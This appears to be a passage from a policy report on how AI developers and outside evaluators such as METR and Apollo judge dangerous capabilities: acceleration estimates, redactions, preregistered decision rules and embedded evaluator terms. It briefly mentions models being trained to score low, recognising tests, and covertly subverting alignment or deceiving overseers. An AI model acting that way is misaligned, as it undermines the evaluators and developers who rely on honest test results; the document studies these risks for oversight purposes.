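Its main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of models or from the scale of the index. The index has no natural unit, so nobody can be certain whether a step from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as large as a step from two hours to four. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

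When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A relatively slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the growth.

An estimate between 1.1 and 2.9 cannot show whether the threshold of two was reached, and METR did not base its judgement on the index alone. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and describe where the important redactions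 were. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not have persuaded every reader.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions while acknowledging that they made METR's work harder to check. His defence has some merit, because publishing methods for faster AI research would worsen the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider cannot tell which redactions were needed for which purpose.

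Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite these limits, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), agrees but complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He reads METR as hinting that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but readers can't check. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding probably doesn't just reflect the team's expectations.

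### How much of the doubling is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

Suppose METR's two central guesses are right. The pace has gone from 1 to 2, and AI is responsible for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so

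A = 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

On this reading, Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before, but AI alone has not doubled its pace. For A to reach 2 with the same 80% share, G would have to be about 2.7, which is within the range that would not have surprised METR. The calculation also leaves out the help that researchers already had from AI before October 2025, and including it would raise A. So the figures are compatible with either verdict on whether AI alone has doubled the pace, even setting aside any dispute about the benchmarks.

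Not everyone at METR would set the threshold there. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but read the assessment after her colleagues had written it. She compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

### Anthropic says the threshold is met

Anthropic did not count the threshold as crossed in its system card for Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly, under a heading that accused the company of gaslighting its readers. He pointed out that METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Those figures are estimates of G, so they do not by themselves prove that AI doubled the pace. But they make a confident "no" hard to defend, and a policy with an early warning threshold should not require proof.

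He also complained more generally that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for these decisions "and then we vibe", and that no one knows in advance which number would change the decision. He thinks most of the decisions have been good, and he had earlier welcomed the August risk report for how much it revealed.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows either basis, so the filing does not strictly contradict the system card of the day before. Acting on a forecast is sensible when safeguards take time to build, but a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic could have made a similar forecast in August, when its private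 estimate was already close to two, and it has not publicly explained why it chose November.

### Better models or better access

| Date (2026) | What was judged | Main evidence | Verdict | What Anthropic held back or controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Models of 15 July | Internal indicators | Faster, but by less than 2 | How close its private estimate was to 2 |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Internal measures; METR's short tests | In line with trends | Supplied most of METR's evidence; could edit its summary |
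| 23 September | Mythos 5.2 | One main task, a questionnaire and an interview | Full automation unlikely | Could edit METR's summary |
| 5 November | Anthropic's pace up to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews | About twice the earlier pace | Redacted most of the key evidence |
| 10 November | Expected future models | Forecast and overall rate of progress | Threshold met | Gave the conclusion, without data to test the forecast |

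Access had its clearest effect in the August report. METR reviewed the same July models that Anthropic had judged, so improvements in the models cannot explain why the verdict changed from "not yet" to "plausibly already". METR had seen the private estimate, which was not available to the public.

Mythos 5.2 allows a second comparison with the model held fixed, because the version METR tested in September appears in the November assessment as "Model 3 Early". In September, METR thought this model probably could not automate AI research by itself. In November, it thought Anthropic was progressing twice as fast. These views are compatible because a company can double its pace with models that still need people to choose the experiments. METR was addressing a different question in November, and had the internal records it needed to answer it.

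The verdict changed in the one day between the system card and the filing. The only reason was the switch from observed to expected progress, since there was no new model this time either.

Mowshowitz reports that the ratio of slopes rose from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9 once METR added newer internal models. Those models were stronger, and they made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump. But METR could include them only because Anthropic had let it see their scores, so the rise of 0.2 reflects both progress and access, and outsiders cannot work out how much each contributed.

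It is just as hard to tell whether Anthropic sped up between July and October. The indicator in the private August report implied a factor of 1.97, and METR judged the factor for October to be about 2. But the two figures come from different measures, and each is uncertain by far more than the factor is likely to change in three months. Anthropic may have passed a factor of two before or after the August report, or may not have reached it yet.

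## Rules that let outsiders check a method choice

METR could use Anthropic's internal records to judge how fast the company was progressing. Most readers have only what developers publish, and in 2025 developers rarely explained in their publications how the test results had led to their conclusions.

### What readers could not check

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, criticised the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published with their latest models. OpenAI's o3 came close to the ceiling on one of the company's four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It did not explain why such high scores were insufficient, or what scores would have changed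 its conclusion.

Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores, so readers couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it called its version of LAB-Bench saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. When it released Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on that test and did not mention the earlier judgement.

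Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating their models. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thought Meta's tests could not have ruled out that its model was dangerous, though he did not think it was. He chose these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem was.

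Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more systematically, against a list of 23 details that a reader would need. At least one report gave 16 of these at least in part. None of the three included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a statement of what results would have refuted its conclusion.

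One of their cases shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single right answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which they had to pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI broke no rule, because SecureBio had not yet published that recommendation when OpenAI ran its test, but OpenAI's readers would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

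Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. It published a mark for each automated biology test of Mythos 5.1 and explained why it gave more weight to experts on the harder threshold. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic set out the threat model for novel weapons, the models' current capabilities, the safeguards and an overall risk assessment. When METR updated its review of another part of that report, it published the old and new versions side by side and explained the differences. METR also tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence the public cannot see.

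Anthropic still hasn't published a rule for combining the results. No reader could have worked out beforehand how highly the experts would have to rate Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic to decide it had crossed the harder threshold.

### What each remedy fixes

Developers could start by writing down the assumptions about threat models, proxy tasks and elicitation that they rely on to rule out a danger. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require this, and to make developers justify each assumption as part of their case for safety. Barnett and Thiergart also think that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well.

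This remedy makes developers justify their choice of method. A developer that uses a quiz to rule out a danger, for example, has to defend the claim that no dangerous model would fail the quiz. But it can write that defence after seeing the score, and it can claim to have drawn out the model's full ability no matter how much computing it used.

If a developer fixes its decision rule before testing, it cannot choose the rule to suit the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an example in which an imaginary developer registers such a rule for a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer will treat a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability, because the test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. It will treat a score of 60% or more as only minor evidence that the model has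 the ability, and will follow it with further tests.

Such a rule fixes the threshold and stops the developer from dismissing the test as uninformative after seeing a high score. But it doesn't fix the test set-up, which can be enough to decide the result. In another of the standard's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% under ordinary conditions and 63.7% with extra software, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. With a threshold of 60%, the developer could get either verdict unless the rule specified which set-up counts.

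Preregistration gives outsiders proof that a developer chose its rule before seeing the results. It works well for an uplift trial, because a developer can't quickly repeat one in secret. It is weaker for an automated test, because a developer could run the test in an afternoon, look at the score and then register its plan. It could also register several plans and cite whichever turned out best. A registry could make the first practice harder by requiring plans before the model finishes training, and it can prevent the second by listing every plan a developer has filed.

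Reed and colleagues propose a looser version. Developers would publish what kind of evidence would indicate a substantially higher risk than they expect, but they wouldn't promise to follow it and could revise their interpretation as they learned more. This would constrain developers very little, but readers could at least see when a developer had changed its mind.

The full STREAM standard has 28 criteria, which its creators checked with 23 experts from government, companies and research. A report gets a point, half a point or nothing for each. Some criteria cover the grader, the human baseline and the elicitation, and others cover the interpretation of the results, including how long staff had to consider them before release and whether anyone notably disagreed. All the information has to be in one document, so an AI developer gets no credit for a human baseline that is only in someone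 else's paper.

A report that follows STREAM discloses most of the choices made in a benchmark, but STREAM doesn't restrict those choices. It grades only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a poor test. Its first version also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so a developer never has to explain why it ran a benchmark instead of a trial. Two other sets of recommendations come closer to asking for that explanation. OpenAI considers third-party reports most useful when they specify which claim the set-up was designed to test. The Canadian government's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators explain why their measures and procedures suit the purpose.

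Developers who publish all their runs can't choose which results to show. Under STREAM, developers report the number of runs and the results under alternative conditions, or state that they tried none. If a model exceeded the risk threshold in five of six set-ups, the one result below it will not much reassure a reader who can see all six. Publishing all runs is like a multiverse analysis, except that it covers only the combinations the developer ran. A developer that never tried a better prompt has no results for one to publish, and outsiders need the computer logs to confirm that no runs are missing.

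In November 2026, Anthropic added its own advice on designing, running and reporting tests in *Building strong safety evaluations*. The company acknowledges at the start that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests someone built. The advice covers tests of propensity, such as how a model responds when a well-meaning user asks for the appropriate dose of a drug. It does not cover how to choose tests of capability, which most of the thresholds in this field concern. These are recommendations, so a developer that ignores them has not broken a promise.

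### A decision rule for a new harvester model

Suppose the harvester manufacturer is about to test a new model. Its threshold is a rise of ten percentage points in beginners' success rate, compared with using manuals and a search engine. Before testing, it files the following plan.

In a quick first test, the model tries to find 300 faults from real beginners' photos and descriptions, using each of four tool set-ups at the largest budget. The manufacturer publishes all four scores. If the highest score shows that the model found at least 5% of the faults, a trial follows, with 200 beginners in each group and one weekend to finish the repair. The results include everyone assigned to a group, and people who drop out are counted as failures.

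| Conclusion | What counts for it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold not reached | The model finds fewer than 5% of the faults, or the trial's 90% interval lies wholly below 10 points | Signs that the model held back; an outsider's set-up that finds 5% or more |
| Threshold reached | The trial's 90% interval lies wholly above 10 points | Signs that the control group gave up, such as doing worse on a task where the model is no help |
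| Undecided, so safeguards stay on | Any other result, or unresolved evidence from the right-hand column | A new test that meets one of the rules above |

The 5% mark depends on the assumption that a model that misses the fault doesn't help with the repair. If so, the model has to find at least 10% of the faults to raise the success rate by ten points, and setting the mark at 5% leaves some room for poor elicitation. An outsider might well object that a beginner who already knows which belt has snapped could still use instructions for replacing it. The manufacturer would then have to add a test of those instructions, and it is much better to have that argument before the scores come in.

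The size of the trial follows from the threshold. If 20% of beginners succeed with or without the model, and the manufacturer wants an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-point rise, each group needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1² ≈ 198 people.

Suppose 40 of the 200 controls succeed, and 50 of the 200 people with the model do. The gain is 5 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about −2 to +12, so the result is undecided and the safeguards stay on. With that control group, a gain of up to about 3 points would rule out the danger and a gain of more than about 17 would confirm it, which leaves a wide undecided range. But the rule prevents the manufacturer from presenting a 5-point gain as reassuring, which it could easily have done otherwise.

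The plan leaves open where the manufacturer recruits its beginners and which faults it includes. It also doesn't show that 10 points is the right threshold. If the manufacturer had chosen 20 points, it could have followed its rule and still ignored a serious danger.

### Outside evaluators and their terms

A developer can follow a good rule badly, and only someone with access to its records would notice. In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which compared the evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators place inside banks. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

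| | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Employee-like for six METR staff, less for the others | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Independence | Evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it | Evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods |
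| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments; the others have more limited rights | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

Anthropic's terms for METR are more generous than those of OpenAI's pilot, at least on access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of partners but agreed that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. He hoped OpenAI would use the pilot to move toward a stronger arrangement.

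The agreed scopes are quite specific. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would be detectable in the models' reasoning. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

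Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what conditions and limits it worked under, which it calls "meta-transparency". Readers need this explanation because a finding of no subversion means little if the evaluators could not see the training runs where subversion was most likely. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist for such explanations, covering who the auditors are, the audit's scope and methods, the resources the auditors could use, the integrity of the process and how anyone can review it.

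Reports should also explain their redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It states at the top that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without that statement, readers could only guess whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the main counterargument.

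The Washington think tank Brookings (2026) put the essential point in the title of an article written soon after the companies' promises, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. An evaluator working inside a company may learn a great deal, but the public learns something only if the evaluator publishes a test that could have come out differently, along with its result. METR had unusually deep access for its November investigation of Anthropic, but Anthropic's redactions left readers with little of the most informative evidence.

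### Who chooses the methods

When a developer tests its own model, it chooses what to claim, how to test the claim and how to interpret the results. An outsider given a few days with the finished model can make some of these choices, but can use only methods that are quick and need no internal records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons such tests can miss risks. A model may do damage inside the company before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

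Employee-like access gives METR a much wider choice of methods. It can read logs, interview staff or look at earlier versions of a model, and can change its plan when something looks odd. But Anthropic chose METR and decided which of its evaluators would get the deepest access.

At OpenAI, the main choices come earlier, when the two sides agree on the scope. Apollo can investigate subversion in several ways, but its four months on subversion will not cover biological weapons. Transluce's task is unusual because it is to review OpenAI's own choice of tests. If those tests miss a kind of deception, Transluce could find the gap without measuring how deceptive the models are. This review is the most direct check on a method choice in any of these arrangements, though six weeks is a short time for it.

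Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a different division of work, in which developers state their safety claims and embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them and report publicly. The proposal concerns the risk that models covertly work against their developers. Evaluators would presumably have a large say in how to test the claims that developers choose.

This division is good because it stops a developer from protecting its claim with an easy test, but the developer could still choose an easy claim. The harvester manufacturer, for example, might claim that its model refuses to explain how to open a pressurised line, and make no claim about the switch that stops the blades. Apollo seems to address this with a minimum list of claims. A summary of another of its posts, from 1 October, refers to four claims that every safety case about such scheming must make.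 A regulator could draw up similar lists for biology and for AI research.

None of these arrangements makes the evaluators fully independent. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported many open questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it owns no shares in the company. It helps to let evaluators publish without a company veto and to use more than one evaluator.

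### Rules that go out of date

The most practical objection to fixed rules is that models change faster than the rules do. If a developer had promised in early 2025 to rely on the Virology Capabilities Test, it would soon have found that every new model passed. To keep the promise, it would have had to keep running a test that could no longer change a decision.

The remedy is to let developers change their rules but require them to record each change, with its date and reason. Anthropic already does part of this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy page lists earlier versions, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, so a rule that nobody could amend would not have lasted long.

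Anthropic also keeps an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, of its safety goals as first worded. In February 2026, it set a goal of building a red-teaming method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined, and said it would judge success by comparing the two sets of findings. In October, it reported that an automated system had met the goal, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Readers can compare the reported result with the original wording, but they still depend on Anthropic's judgement of which findings were more substantial.

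The reasons for a change matter more than its date. Anthropic's log of changes to its goals includes a correction of a mistyped deadline, which needs no further explanation. It also includes a judgement that the company had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of a research goal, and a reader would want to know which parts it had not achieved.

For a threshold or a test, the record should also state which results the developer had already seen. Outsiders did not have this information when Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons shortly before publishing its results for Mythos 5.1. A developer can remove most of the suspicion by applying both the old and the new rule to the next model. The harvester manufacturer might write: "3 March. Beginners now send the model live video, so the quick test will use video instead of photographs. We have no results for the new model yet, and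 will report its score both ways." The change did no harm if both versions give the same verdict, and otherwise readers can see what the dispute is about.

Mowshowitz makes a deeper criticism in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the whole system rests on trust because Anthropic can change its policy at any time. He is right that a public record doesn't stop a developer from loosening its rules. It only makes the loosening visible, and someone else, such as a regulator or a customer, has to be willing to act on it.

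### Secrets and leaked tests

Developers have good reasons to keep detailed test plans and questions private. A detailed plan for a biological weapons evaluation could help an attacker, and published questions may end up in the next model's training data.

Removing a few words is often enough to make a test question safe to publish. STREAM's sample question asks for a way to enhance a pathogen, with the pathogen and trait blacked out. Readers can still see that the task calls for a long, step-by-step laboratory procedure rather than a fact from a textbook. Publishing only one question also gives future models little to train on. Anthropic published no example from the private set of 33 biological weapons questions it used for Claude Opus 4, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested memory or planning.

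Where even that is too risky, a developer can register its plan confidentially with an outside body, such as the government AI institutes that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest for uplift trials. The procedure could have four steps:

1. The developer files the claim, the tests, the set-ups and the decision rule before testing begins.
2. The outside body checks that the plan is specific enough to follow, and publishes the date and a digital fingerprint of the file. (A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, which comes out different if anyone changes a word.)
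3. The developer files any amendments in the same way, with reasons.
4. After the tests, the outside body compares the full results with the plan and publishes a statement on whether the developer followed it.

STREAM uses the last step for sensitive details in general and gives developers full credit for information that an independent party has seen and vouched for. The public has to trust that party, which is easier if its staff understand the tests and do not depend on the developer for money.

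Outside evaluators also need privacy, because a developer that can watch them work may learn their questions and train the next model to answer them safely. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that nobody can fully trust an evaluator's independence or results unless both the evaluator and the developer have privacy. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises and computers have difficulty getting it. A registry could help by holding an evaluator's private tests where the developer can't see them.

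### Rules that invite gaming

A developer that knows the threshold is 60% may try to keep its model's score just below it. It could use a weak prompt, stop testing after the first low score, or train the model to do badly on that type of question. STREAM cites Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning of what can happen when a company controls its own safety evidence.

Relying on overall judgement does not solve this problem, because a developer that can weigh the evidence however it likes after seeing the results has no need to manipulate a test. To get the result it wants under a fixed rule, it has to do something that an outsider with the logs could catch, such as using a worse set-up than the one it registered.

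Developers can also make a rule harder to game. They can count the highest score, as in the harvester plan, so that they gain nothing by using a weak prompt. They can let an outside evaluator add a few unannounced tests. They can write the rule so that a developer may always be more cautious than it requires, but needs a published reason and an outsider's agreement to be less cautious. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have applied its expanded safeguards to Mythos 5.1 without any paperwork, as it did, but removing safeguards after a model had passed the danger thresholds would have required an argument that someone outside the company accepted.
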